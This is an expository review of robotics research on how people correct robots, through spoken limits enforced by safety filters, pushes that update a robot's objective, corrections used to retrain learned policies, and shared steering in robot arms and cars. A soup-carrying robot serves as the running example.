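Conditions such as "yes, but slower" and "keep away from the vase" restrict how the robot reaches its goal without changing the goal. VLAs can be poor at following such wording, so the obvious method of adding the condition to the instruction may not work. *LangForce* (2026) describes a VLA that succeeded in 44.6% of trials when trained without instructions, compared with 47.8% when trained with them. The scenes were so similar to those in training that the model could usually work out the task from the picture. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) adds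 that many VLAs use language mainly to set the goal, which is little help to someone who wants the robot to reach the same goal more slowly.

A safety filter enforces the condition outside the policy by checking each movement the robot is about to make and replacing only those that would break a limit. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets people add limits to such a filter while a wheeled robot is driving. When someone says "avoid the floor mat and weights", an object detector draws a box around them in the camera image. The software uses depth measurements to project the box onto the floor and adds it to the areas the robot must not enter.

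Forbidding the area itself is not enough, because a robot just outside it may be moving too fast to avoid it. For every position and heading, the filter therefore calculates

safety value = max over possible steering (min over time (distance to the forbidden area))

The value is the closest distance the robot would come to the area if it steered as well as it could, with distances inside the area counted as negative. If the value is below zero, the robot will enter the area whatever it does. The filter lets the planner control the robot while the value is safely positive and takes control when the value is near zero.

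In two simulated homes, only the version of the system that combined spoken limits with a filter kept the robot out of the forbidden area and avoided collisions. A real robot using this system took 26 seconds to drive around a taped-off area, while one that ignored the tape cut through in 18. The size of the area the system marked depended on the wording. In the simulated home gym, it was about 0.8 times the true size for "floormat and weights" but four times too large for "exercise station".

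The limit also has to come early enough. Santos and colleagues gave the command 6, 9 or 12 seconds into a run, and recalculating the safety values took about three seconds. The simulated robot could not stop and wait for the update because its minimum speed was 0.1 m/s. After the 12-second command, it could not avoid the area completely, so it left as fast as it could. At the speed used for carrying soup, a robot travels 75 centimetres in three seconds and needs another 6 centimetres to brake. Somebody who says "keep away from the vase" when the vase is half a metre ahead is too late, unless the robot slows down as soon as it hears a voice.

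### Limits on speed and distance

An instruction to move more slowly cannot be represented as a forbidden area. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) uses a language model to turn each remark into a short form with fields for the type of limit, the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speeds. For "Move slowly near the sofa", the model fills in the sofa and a speed. The filter then simulates many possible movements a short way ahead and picks a safe one. This takes 2 to 10 milliseconds per control step and avoids the three-second recalculation. The language model runs separately and does not delay the filter. It filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight.

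The table gives results from simulated homes and public spaces. Each row covers two to six instructions, with five runs of each.

| Kind of limit | Example | Robot kept to the limit | Robot also reached its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | "Avoid going beneath the table" | 100% | 92% |
| Distance | "Stay away from chairs" | 100% | 80% |
| Speed | "Move slowly on the carpet" | 93% | 90% |
| Combined | "Avoid table + move slowly on carpet" | 93% | 73% |
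| Vague warning | "Be extra careful near stairs" | 100% | 60% |

The robot nearly always kept to the limit but did not always reach its goal. In some runs it overestimated the size of the forbidden area, and in others the filter kept overriding the planner until time ran out. The tests were also easier than working in a real kitchen, because the robot had perfect sensors and received every instruction before it set off.

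If the soup robot cannot meet a condition such as "only if you go slower", it no longer has permission to deliver. It should then take the soup to the stove or the counter instead, if it can get there within the limit.

Spoken limits work less well on robot arms. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trained a single filter to enforce instructions such as "avoid the wine bottle" on a simulated arm. Using only camera images, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 76% to 46% in a block-moving task, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. The arm often jittered in front of the obstacle without getting past it. The filter also took about 220 milliseconds to choose each movement, while the arm's controller needed one every 50. A simpler version took 43 milliseconds but performed worse overall.

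A limit such as "don't spill any" is harder still, because no fixed distance defines a spill. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether 11 vision-language models could tell when a robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid, for example by touching, tipping or spilling it. The best model overall caught only 56% of the violations. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety research, also finds weak formal support for long tasks that involve physical contact. For now, a designer can approximate "don't spill any" with limits on the pot's tilt and acceleration.

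### Answering the person who sets the condition

A person who says "slower" also needs to know whether the robot understood. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a robot called BRIDGE that replies to such requests. Eighteen people aged 74 to 90 had it scratch an arm, feed them apple sauce and wipe a forearm with a dry cloth. They could change its position, speed and force by speaking, and BRIDGE either confirmed the change or asked what they meant.

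A language model turns each remark into a multiplier. A plain "faster" doubles the speed and a plain "slower" halves it, while "slightly" and "much" adjust the size of the change. For an increase near a part of the body, the multiplier fades with distance *d*:

multiplier = 1 + (*k* − 1) × e^(−*d*² ÷ 2σ²)

Here *k* is the requested change and σ is 7 centimetres. "Press harder near my wrist" doubles the force at the wrist, but raises it by 61% 7 centimetres away and by 14% at 14 centimetres. Changes also accumulate, so if the soup robot followed the same rule, two people who each said "slower" would cut its speed to a quarter, and the 16-second walk would take 64 seconds.

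The robot paused when a person finished speaking and resumed with the new movement an average of 1.7 seconds later. A pause of this length is acceptable when the robot is carrying a spoonful of apple sauce, but a robot carrying soup would do better to slow down than to stop every time someone at the table speaks.

Each participant also tried a silent version that made the same changes but never replied, and a version that paused and then ignored them. They felt as successful and as much in control with the silent version as with BRIDGE. But with BRIDGE they were more confident that the robot had understood and found it easier to tell what had changed, and all of them preferred it. BRIDGE asked for clarification after 17% of remarks, and participants welcomed these questions. Opinions of the confirmations were more mixed, and one person thought they could become annoying over time.

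Participants easily noticed when the version that ignored them failed to scratch the right place. In the wiping task, though, at least three-quarters rated their success with it at 5 or more out of 7, and some reported changes in force that had not happened. Someone who asks a robot to go slower may therefore wrongly believe that it has. If the robot understood the words but failed to slow down, a spoken "OK" would strengthen that belief. The soup robot should measure its speed after the change and report it, for example by saying "now at half speed".

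## Correcting a robot by pushing it

A person standing beside the robot can also change its path by hand, without describing the change in words. An owner who thinks the pot is too high can press down on the robot's forearm. What the robot does after the owner lets go depends on how its designer chose to treat the force.

Most designers choose a compliant robot, which gives way to a push and then returns to its old path. It uses impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a shock absorber tied it to the planned path:

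restoring force = *K* × (planned position − actual position) + *B* × (planned speed − actual speed)

*K* is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and *B* is the damping. If *K* is 200 newtons per metre, holding the pot 15 centimetres below its planned height takes 30 newtons, about the weight of three litres of water. The spring lifts the pot back up as soon as the owner lets go, so the owner has to walk alongside and keep pressing to hold it low all the way to the table.

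In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) start from the view that people often push a robot because it is doing something wrong. Such a push carries information about what the person wants, which the robot can use to replan the rest of the job. The group first published this method in 2017.

### From a push to a new path

The robot needs a list of features, which are measurable aspects of a path such as the pot's height, its tilt or its distance from a laptop. Each feature has a weight, and together they give the path a cost:

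cost = θ · Φ(path)

Φ is the list of feature totals along the path and θ is the list of weights. The dot means the robot multiplies each total by its weight and adds up the results. It then follows the path with the lowest cost. The robot does not know the right weights, so it estimates them from the pushes it receives.

It begins by estimating the path the person would have preferred, which it gets by bending the planned path in the direction of the push:

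pushed path = planned path + μ*A*⁻¹*U*

*U* contains the force of the push at the moment it happened and zero at every other moment. The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix *A* links each point on the path to its neighbours, so multiplying by its inverse, *A*⁻¹, spreads the bend along the path and leaves the two ends where they were. The robot then compares the features of the two paths and changes the weights:

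new θ = old θ − α × (Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path))

The learning rate α sets how much a single push changes the weights. If a push lowers a feature, that feature's weight rises, and paths with a lot of it get a higher cost. (The 2021 paper uses rewards instead of costs, so the minus sign becomes a plus.) Finally, the robot replans with the new weights and follows the new path, still giving way to any further push.

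Suppose the soup robot plans to carry the pot 0.40 metres above tabletop height, and the owner pushes it down to 0.25 metres halfway there. The path has five points, with the first and last fixed. With the version of *A* used in the experiments, the bend shrinks evenly on both sides of the push, so the points next to it move down half as far.

| Height in metres | Start | Point 2 | Point 3 (push) | Point 4 | End | Total |
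|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Pushed path | 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.40 | 1.70 |
| Replanned path | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 1.63 |

The height total falls by 0.30. If the weight on height was 0 and α is 1, the new weight is 0 − 1 × (−0.30) = 0.30. The last row also depends on a penalty for abrupt movement, which keeps the robot from diving towards the floor. In this example, the penalty is twice the sum of the squared changes in height from point to point.

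The robot was at point 3 when the owner pushed it, so only the last two points matter. At point 4, a compliant robot would be back at 0.40 metres, one that only bent its path would be at 0.325, and one that learned from the push would be at about 0.29. The difference grows on longer jobs because the new weight applies everywhere, so a robot pushed closer to one table will also stay lower over the next. In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, the robot that learned needed four corrections to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop, and a robot that only bent its path needed more.

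This update rule keeps only the robot's single best estimate of the weights. Ideally, the robot would keep a probability for every possible set of weights and plan using all of them, but that takes too long while someone is pushing its arm. In a small simulated task, the rule's shortfall from the ideal path was 0.62 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.55 for a slower calculation that kept probabilities.

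### What happened when people pushed

Ten people tried the method on a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. The arm started each task with a wrong objective, so it tilted the cup, held it too high or passed it over a laptop. Each participant corrected a learning version and a purely compliant version, with two attempts at every task. Since people might disagree about the best path, the researchers chose one and showed it to the participants beforehand.

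When the robot learned, participants pushed less hard and for less time, and the robot's paths came closer to the right one (p < 0.0001 for all three). On seven-point scales, their ratings rose from 1.7 to 5.1 for how well the robot understood them and from 1.25 to 5.1 for how little effort it needed from them. But they did not find the learning robot any more predictable. One participant reported that after a hard enough push, the robot would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode". This could be dangerous with hot soup, because an owner who presses the pot down a little and feels it keep sinking may grab it. A short spoken notice, such as "carrying it lower", would help.

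People also change things they did not mean to. A hand that presses the pot down may tip it slightly, and the update rule would then count the tipping as part of the correction. To prevent this, Losey and colleagues put all features on the same scale and update only the one that changed most. If a push changes the height by 0.30 and the tilt by 0.10, the robot learns only about height.

Twelve people compared the single-feature rule with the original one. In one task the cup was too high, and in the other it was also at the wrong angle. With the single-feature rule, the robot changed its weights in the wrong direction less often in both tasks, and when both features were wrong it ended with a more accurate objective. When only the height was wrong, the rule protected the cup's angle, which had been right from the start, but the robot learned the height less accurately than with the original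 rule.

Participants felt that they had less to undo with the single-feature rule, but they pushed just as hard and as long, and the robot's actual paths were no better overall. The rule therefore improved what the robot had learned by the end more than how well it performed the task at the time.

### Several pushes with one purpose

A big pot has two handles, so the soup robot may need both arms. Suppose the owner wants the pot further left, away from the child, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one handle and tilts the pot, and the second moves the other handle and levels it. A robot that interprets each push separately may infer from the first that its owner doesn't mind a tilted pot.

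Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, built a method that reads such pushes together. For each candidate set of weights θ, the robot calculates a score:

score(θ) = sum over all pushes of (*d*^(*K* − *i*) × *R*ᵢ(θ)) − γ × (sum of squared forces)

Here *K* is the number of pushes so far, and *R*ᵢ(θ) is how good the path is after push number *i* if θ is what the person wants. The decay *d* makes earlier pushes count for less, and γ is the price of the person's effort. The robot then compares this score with the best that any *K* pushes could have achieved for the same θ:

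chance of these pushes, given θ ≈ e^(score(θ) − best possible score(θ))

Effort matters because people avoid pushing without a reason. If the owner didn't care about tilt, part of the effort in the second push would have been wasted, so that push is evidence that the owner does care.

Nine people tested the method on two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of the table. They had to redirect the bag without squeezing or stretching it, and the robot had to infer which of three objectives they had in mind. It was right 82% of the time when it treated the pushes as a sequence. When it treated them separately, it was right 31% of the time, about as good as guessing (33%). A robot that used only the final path, after all the pushes, was right 53% of the time.

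In a simulated task with 15 people, the final path was about as informative as the sequence of corrections when there was one robot to correct, but much less informative when there were two. The final path is also available only after the corrections end, which may be too late to be useful. The sequence method requires a slow search for the best possible scores, so the robot does this search in advance for a sample of possible objectives. It will misread a person who wants something outside that sample.

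### Pushes the robot cannot explain

All of these methods assume that the person cares about one of the features the robot tracks. Suppose the guest twists the robot's wrist to turn a pot handle away from the child. The robot has features for height and tilt but none for where the handle points. The twist happens to lower the pot a little, so the robot learns to carry soup lower. It would learn the same thing if the child stumbled against its arm. It could even mistake extra soup for a gentle push if it has not allowed for the added weight. An extra litre presses down with about ten newtons, which lowers the pot by 5 centimetres on the soft spring described earlier.

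Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot ask whether any objective it knows would explain the push. It calculates the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A person who wanted that change would have pushed in roughly that way. The robot's confidence in its own explanation is

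β = *k* ÷ (2λ × (‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²))

where *u* is the actual push, *u*\* is the gentlest equivalent, *k* is the number of independent directions a push can have, and λ is the weight the model gives to human effort. The double bars stand for the size of the push.

Suppose the owner and the guest each push with 30 newtons. The owner presses almost straight down, and a push of 29 newtons would have lowered the pot just as far. The difference between the squares is 900 − 841 = 59. The guest's twist lowers the pot only incidentally, and 10 newtons straight down would have had the same effect, so the difference is 900 − 100 = 800. The robot's confidence is therefore about 14 times higher for the owner's push. (The real system uses torques at the joints, but the comparison works in the same way.)

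The value of β means little by itself. The robot compares it with values from earlier volunteers, whose aims the researchers knew, and gets a probability *p* that the known features explain the push. The update becomes, in slightly simplified form,

new θ = old θ − α × *p* × (Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path))

In the worked example, the weight on height rose by 0.30. With *p* at 0.9 it would rise by 0.27, and with *p* at 0.1 by 0.03.

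Twelve people tried this on four cup-carrying tasks. The robot had a feature for what they were asked to correct in only two of the tasks. Estimating the confidence made no difference in those two, but in the others it made the robot stray less from the right behaviour (p = 0.001). Participants also noticed less unwanted learning. They did not feel that the robot understood them better or did the job better. This is unsurprising, since the robot had avoided learning something false but still could not learn what they wanted.

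If the robot ignores the guest's twist and keeps to its plan, the guest has contested the way it holds the pot and received neither a change nor an answer. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could discard such pushes when it works close to somebody, but could stop and ask when it shares a task with them. Asking seems better in the soup example, though the robot should slow down to ask, "I felt that. What should I change?"

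The confidence estimate can also be high when the robot's inference is wrong. In a related test, 12 people guided the arm through a whole movement while keeping a cup away from their bodies. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop. The robot had a feature for laptops but none for people, and from those paths it confidently inferred that the people were protecting the laptop. A robot with a longer list of features will more often have one that fits by coincidence.

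Accidents are harder still, because the method measures how efficient a push is, not whether anyone meant it. A child who falls straight down onto the arm could produce a very efficient push, and the robot would then carry near-boiling soup closer to the child's height. A designer can guard against this with a limit that no push can change, such as a minimum carrying height when a child is nearby.

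A quick second push may not undo the first. In the experiments, the robot's arm still gave way when pushed while the robot was replanning, but the robot didn't register the push or learn from the movement.

### Corrections to learned policies

Many newer robots have no list of weights to update. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), the importance of height is encoded somewhere among millions or billions of parameters, so researchers now record people's corrections and train the model on them afterwards.

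Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, mounted a handle on a robot arm, with a force sensor and a key for marking when a correction starts and ends. The robot's learned policy keeps running while the person pushes, so the person can feel how it is moving the arm and add to that motion. The key also makes it less likely that an accidental push, such as a bump from a passing child, will be taken for a correction, since no one would be pressing the key.

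A push shifts only the current movement. After 50 attempts with corrections, the researchers trained a residual policy, a small network that adds adjustments to the original policy's movements. The residual policy can react to contact much faster because it updates 50 times a second, while the original updates once. The success rate rose from 40% to 100% for flipping books upright on a shelf, and from 20% to 70% for fitting a belt around two pulleys. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

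When people corrected the robot by taking over the arm completely instead of pushing against the running policy, success was 45 percentage points lower with the books and 30 lower with the belt. The trained robot sometimes reproduced the abrupt switch between robot and person as jerky movement. Training the original policy directly on the corrections lowered success by an average of 30 points with the books and 15 with the belt, compared with leaving it unchanged.

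*ForceRFT* (2026) uses a similar arrangement with a VLA. The original policy, based on the small model SmolVLA, stays frozen, and an added network adjusts its movements using force measurements from the wrist. The network learns from human corrections and from whether the robot's own attempts succeed. In tasks that included inserting plugs and wiping a whiteboard, ForceRFT did better than versions trained only on demonstrations or only to imitate corrections.

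A person can give this kind of correction without touching the robot. *FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets people nudge an arm by holding a button on a virtual-reality controller and moving their hand. When they release the button, the nudge fades and the original policy resumes. Later, about 30 minutes of training on the recorded nudges produces a small add-on to the policy and a gate that controls when the add-on applies.

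The team selected four difficult situations in each of four tasks and tested each situation ten times. The original policy succeeded in 4 of 160 attempts, the policy with the add-on in 134, and the fully retrained policy in 147. But full retraining helped less with the robot's ordinary work. Across 30 other starting positions per task, it raised success from 50% to 57.5%, while the add-on raised it to 65%.

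One of the add-on's worst failures occurred when two difficult situations were close together but needed corrections in different directions. The robot applied the same correction to both and succeeded in only three of ten attempts at one of them. This could easily happen in a kitchen. If an owner nudges the pot left on Monday because of a guest's elbow, and right on Tuesday because of the child, the robot may end up always going right.

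The table compares how long a correction lasts in each design.

| Design | After the person lets go | On later jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant arm | Returns to the old path | No change |
| Arm that updates its weights | Follows a new path for the rest of the job | Changes only if the robot keeps the new weights |
| Learned policy with pushes on a handle | Returns to the policy's own movements | Changes after training |
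| Learned policy with nudges from a controller | Nudge fades and the policy resumes | Changes after about half an hour of training |

A push therefore corrects a robot running a learned policy for no longer than it corrects an older compliant arm. An owner who wants the pot lower tonight has to keep pressing, and will see the benefit only when the robot makes soup at a later time.

Researchers are also trying to learn from the timing of people's corrections. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*. They assumed that people usually see a robot's behaviour as getting worse in the moments before they correct it. Comparing those moments with one another helped to predict when people would intervene, while comparing the corrected path with the robot's original plan helped to infer their goal. Using both comparisons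 worked well for predicting interventions and inferring goals, even for people whose corrections were not used in training.

Xu and colleagues had found that training on the moments just before a correction made their robot worse. That is consistent with Wang and Fitzgerald's result, because Xu's robot imitated those moments, whereas Wang and Fitzgerald used them as examples of things getting worse. A soup robot that could predict a correction could slow down before anyone had to reach for it.

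The timing of a push is ambiguous, though. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) started from the expectation that people who trust a highly competent robot will assume it is about to succeed, and so wait until it is too late to correct it. If that is right, an owner who pushes late may have been trusting the robot rather than having no objection until then.

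### Who cannot push

Pushing a robot arm takes strength. The arm in Xu and colleagues' experiments had a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so holding it 15 centimetres off its path would take 150 newtons, about the force needed to lift 15 kilograms. This stiffness suits the small adjustments the handle was made for, but 150 newtons is far too much for many older people. A designer can make the arm less stiff, but a heavy pot would then make it sag. Someone with a tremor may be strong enough but push in several directions at once, which the robot could treat as an unexplained push.

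The person also has to be able to reach the robot. An owner on the sofa can't push it, and a wheelchair user may be unable to get past the table to its arm. A seated guest who can reach 70 centimetres has less than three seconds to push a robot approaching at 0.25 m/s before it arrives. A child may be able to reach the robot but should not touch a machine holding hot soup. Many adults would keep their hands away too, since a sideways shove, like hard braking, can spill a full pot. For these people, speech or a remote control is a better way to correct the robot, while someone who can hold the arm throughout might prefer to steer it jointly with the robot.

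The experiments provide little evidence about any of them. Everyone in the two studies by Losey and colleagues was between 18 and 34, and all but one had a technical background. Bobu and colleagues' main study was similar, with participants aged 18 to 30. They pushed a robot carrying a cup, and the researchers had chosen the robot's few features to be easy to understand.

A robot that learns from every push may give other people more influence than its owner wants. Force sensors in the joints measure how hard somebody pushes but don't identify the person, so a visiting child has the same influence over the robot's weights as the owner. A more cautiously designed robot would give way to anybody's push but change its later behaviour only after a push that the owner had marked, for example with a key like the one on Xu and colleagues' handle.

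## Steering while the automation stays on

A person who pushes a compliant arm works against the robot's plan until they let go. In shared control, the person and the machine influence the same movement at the same time, and the designer decides how much influence each has. For example, the owner could steer the soup robot with a joystick while the robot kept walking and held the pot level. Many drivers already do something similar in cars that keep themselves in the middle of a lane.

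### Blending two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many older ways of helping a person operate a robot remotely come down to a weighted average:

*u* = (1 − *a*) × human command + *a* × robot command

Here *u* is the movement the robot carries out, and *a* is the robot's share of the authority, from 0 to 1. At 0 the person has full remote control, and at 1 the joystick has no effect. The formula also covers automation that switches off when someone touches the controls, because *a* then drops straight to 0.

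To work out its own command, the robot has to guess where the person wants to go. The simplest guess is the nearest goal. Suppose the owner steers the soup robot straight towards the table, 4 metres away, and after 2 metres the kitchen counter is 1 metre to one side. The counter is now nearer than the table, so the robot guesses the counter. A better method takes the route so far into account:

detour = distance covered + shortest distance still to go − shortest distance from the start

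chance of a goal is proportional to e^(−detour)

The detour for the table is zero. Reaching the counter this way would take 3 metres instead of the direct 2.24, a detour of 0.76 metres. If both goals were equally likely at the start, the robot now puts the probability of the table at 68% and the counter at 32%. In Dragan and Srinivasa's test on recordings of real users, a method of this kind identified the right goal for significantly more of each movement than the nearest-goal method did.

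The robot then has to turn its guess into a value for *a*. One of their measures of confidence is

confidence = max(0, 1 − distance to the predicted goal ÷ *D*)

where *D* is the distance beyond which the robot has no confidence at all. If *D* is 2 metres, confidence is 25% at a metre and a half from the goal and 75% at half a metre. A "timid" robot raises *a* as its confidence grows but never takes full charge. An "aggressive" one takes over as soon as its confidence passes a threshold.

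Distance is weak evidence of what somebody wants, though. If the soup robot has wrongly picked the spot beside the guest's elbow, its own share of the steering carries it closer to that spot. This raises its confidence, which raises its share further.

Using the probability of the goal has a different weakness, which *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) points out. One goal can look much more likely than the others the robot knows about and still be wrong. For example, the owner might be heading for the sideboard when the robot knows only about the table and the counter. If somebody going to the table would steer this way one time in a hundred, and somebody going to the counter one time in a thousand, the robot gives the table a probability of 91%. The paper instead sets the robot's share of control by how well the robot's best guess explains the steering,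 much as a robot can check whether any objective it knows explains a push.

### When the commands disagree

The formula gives awkward results when the person and the robot steer in opposite directions. In this table, the owner steers left at 0.25 m/s and the robot plans to go right at the same speed.

| Robot's share *a* | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Moves left at 0.25 m/s |
| 0.2 | Moves left at 0.15 m/s |
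| 0.5 | Moves neither way |
| 0.8 | Moves right at 0.15 m/s |
| 1 | Moves right at 0.25 m/s |

At 0.5 the commands cancel. At 0.8 the robot overrides the owner, who would have to command 1 m/s to the left to keep the robot still. If the joystick only goes up to 0.25 m/s, pushing it harder has no effect.

Dragan and Srinivasa proved that a person can nearly always escape such a stalemate. The person is permanently stuck only if the robot directly opposes every possible command with exactly the share that cancels it. In the kitchen, the owner could escape by, for example, steering backwards or waiting for the robot to change its guess, but they would have to think of that with a pot of near-boiling soup hanging in front of them.

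Cancelling is more dangerous when the robot is also moving forward. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) warns that averaging a safe human command with a safe robot command can produce an unsafe path. If the child is sitting straight ahead, the owner might steer to pass 60 centimetres to the left while the robot's plan passes 60 centimetres to the right. With equal shares, the sideways parts cancel and the robot walks into the child. With *a* at 0.8, it passes 36 centimetres to the right, closer than either command alone would have taken it. A safety filter therefore has to check the blended movement, because checking the two commands separately would miss the problem.

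Replanning avoids the need to average the person's command with the robot's. ETH Board's *Autonomous steering system keeps human drivers engaged* describes a car steering system that recalculates its route whenever the driver turns the wheel, instead of switching off. If someone steered a soup robot built this way firmly to the left, it would plan a route to the left of the child, and the two commands would then agree. The car system can also compete with the driver to avoid a sudden collision. Its developers have tried it in simulators and with five drivers on a test course, conditions very different from ordinary traffic.

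### How people got on with a robot that shared the steering

Eight students tried timid and aggressive help in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment. Each steered a robot arm by moving their own arm, which a camera tracked, to grasp one of two objects on a table. The researchers made some objects hard to reach and arranged for the robot to guess the wrong object in half the tasks. The tasks took about 28 seconds on average.

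A wrong guess added an average of 30 seconds and aggressive help added 19, but those averages depend on how often the robot was wrong. When the object was hard to reach and the robot guessed correctly, every participant was faster with aggressive help. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help saves time overall if the robot guesses wrongly less than 16% of the time. That threshold is based only on time, and a wrong guess with hot soup could do far more harm than a slow delivery.

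Some participants preferred timid help on easy tasks, even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements without realising they were no longer controlling it. They thought the robot matched their movements very well, and had no reason to think otherwise while its guess was right. When the guess was wrong, people quickly steered against the robot, which lowered its confidence and gave them back control.

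Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, made that reaction part of the rule for *a*. Their system blends commands while a person corrects a robot's learned policy, and it calculates a target for the robot's share as

*a* = f(similarity) × f(confidence)

f(*w*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(*w* − *M* − 0.5)))

Similarity is 1 if the two commands point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. Confidence is high when the scene resembles the robot's training data. *M* is how hard the person is pressing the controller, from 0 to 1.

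If someone presses gently (*M* = 0.3) in the robot's own direction in a familiar scene, the robot's target share of control is 0.78. If they press just as gently in the opposite direction, the target falls to almost zero. Pressing as hard as possible also brings it close to zero, whichever way the robot was going. At each step the actual share moves halfway to its target, so control shifts quickly but smoothly.

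In a simulated coffee-making task, the robot took 0.20 seconds to start closely following the person's direction and speed under a good blending rule, 1.15 seconds under a fixed share of 0.5, and 0.15 seconds when control was handed over completely. At soup-carrying speed, it would travel 5, 29 and 4 centimetres in those times. A good blending rule therefore responds almost as quickly as a full handover and much faster than a crude rule such as the fixed share.

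Fourteen people with little or no experience of robot arms compared this system with a full handover on two real tasks, stowing a can in a cupboard and scooping almonds into a bag. They finished faster with blending and spent less time intervening. The study found no reliable difference in how hard the work felt or in whether people knew when to correct the robot, but with 14 people it could easily have missed one. Smith and colleagues measured the changes of control as 57% smoother with blending. Participants did not notice, though the difference would matter more if the robot were carrying a full pot of soup. Blending also produced better training data. A robot trained on experts' blended corrections succeeded in 70% of attempts at the cupboard task, compared with 40% after training on full handovers.

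### Cars that keep steering

Cars provide evidence from people who use shared control in daily life. Partial driving automation keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Sometimes the driver wants to move over a little within the lane, perhaps to give a lorry more room. In a car with cooperative steering, lane centring stays on while the driver steers.

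The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, grades cars on whether a driver can steer while the automation stays on. *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) describes its test, in which a driver at about 72 km/h gently steers to within 30 centimetres of the lane line, holds that position for at least five seconds and lets go.

| Grade | What the lane centring does | Penalty points |
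|---|---|---|
| Good | Stays on throughout | 0 |
| Acceptable | Pauses, returns within three seconds of the driver letting go, and clearly indicates the change | 3 |
| Marginal | Does the same without a clear indication | 6 |
| Poor | Switches off until the driver reactivates it | 10 |

A car needs fewer than ten points across all the tests for a good overall rating, so it can't get one if its automation switches off when the driver steers. The institute penalizes this because it may discourage drivers from steering at all.

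IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports an online survey that supports this reasoning. The 1,260 participants regularly used partial automation in cars they owned. When the driver steered within the lane, the Ford and Nissan systems stayed on, but the General Motors and Tesla systems of the time stopped their steering support. Drivers had to reactivate Tesla's by hand, while GM's could resume by itself, sometimes after a delay, once the driver had returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering.

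Participants watched three videos that put them in the driver's seat with the automation on. In one, the road was clear. In another, they overtook a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line beside them, and in the third, the pickup and trailer were weaving. Owners of the cooperative systems were 40% less likely than the other group to say they would pass the steady trailer hands-free, and 48% less likely for the weaving one. The two groups gave similar answers about driving hands-free on the clear road. Owners of the cooperative systems were also 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side on the clear road, and 26% and 29% more likely in the two trailer videos.

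These are stated intentions, and people watching a video risk nothing by giving the responsible answer. Two earlier IIHS studies found that drivers using partial automation do not always pay attention, even when the car monitors and reminds them. The owners also chose their own cars, so people who like to keep their hands on the wheel may have bought different brands. Hands-free capability seems less likely to explain the difference between the groups, because each group included one system that allowed hands-free driving (Ford's or GM's) and one that did not.

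*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) reports that most owners in every group thought their system was cooperative. If Tesla and GM owners believed their cars kept helping, it is odd that the real design should affect their answers. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that the influence is implicit. Drivers who have to reactivate a system repeatedly may become reluctant to steer without knowing why. That is plausible, but a one-time survey cannot separate this effect from differences between the owners.

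Testing the explanation would require recordings of what drivers do on real roads, ideally in the same model of car with cooperative steering turned on and off. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (2026), a session at the InCabin USA conference, was still presenting the 1,260-owner survey in June 2026. The survey describes the four brands' systems as they were at the time of the study, and carmakers can change steering behaviour with a software update.

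### Steering a VLA with a few tokens

A blending formula can average a VLA's command with the person's, but this can spoil a movement that the model planned as a whole. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) introduces Token Steering, in which the person writes the beginning of the movement and the model finishes it.

This approach works with VLAs that build each action chunk token by token, because each token depends on the ones before it. The model used, π0-FAST, represents a chunk as a mixture of slow and fast changes and puts the slow ones first, so the early tokens carry the general direction of the movement and the later ones carry fine adjustments.

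When the user presses a key for left, right, forward, back, up or down, the software calculates the joint speeds that would move the hand that way and converts them into tokens. It substitutes the first few of these for the model's own tokens, which doesn't require retraining the model. The model then generates the remaining tokens based on the substituted ones, its camera images and the instruction.

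The number of tokens has a similar effect to the person's share in the blending formula. Chan and Kao told a robot to put "the block" in a bowl surrounded by four blocks, and used the keys to send the robot towards one of them.

| Tokens inserted | Robot took the intended block | Path efficiency (1 is a straight line) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.56 |

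One token hardly steered the robot, which picked the intended block at close to the 25% rate expected by chance. Two tokens were enough. Adding more only made the path less direct, and the robot tended to overshoot the block because the model had less room to refine the movement. When Chan and Kao put two tokens later in the sequence, the robot still delivered a block but was less likely to deliver the intended one.

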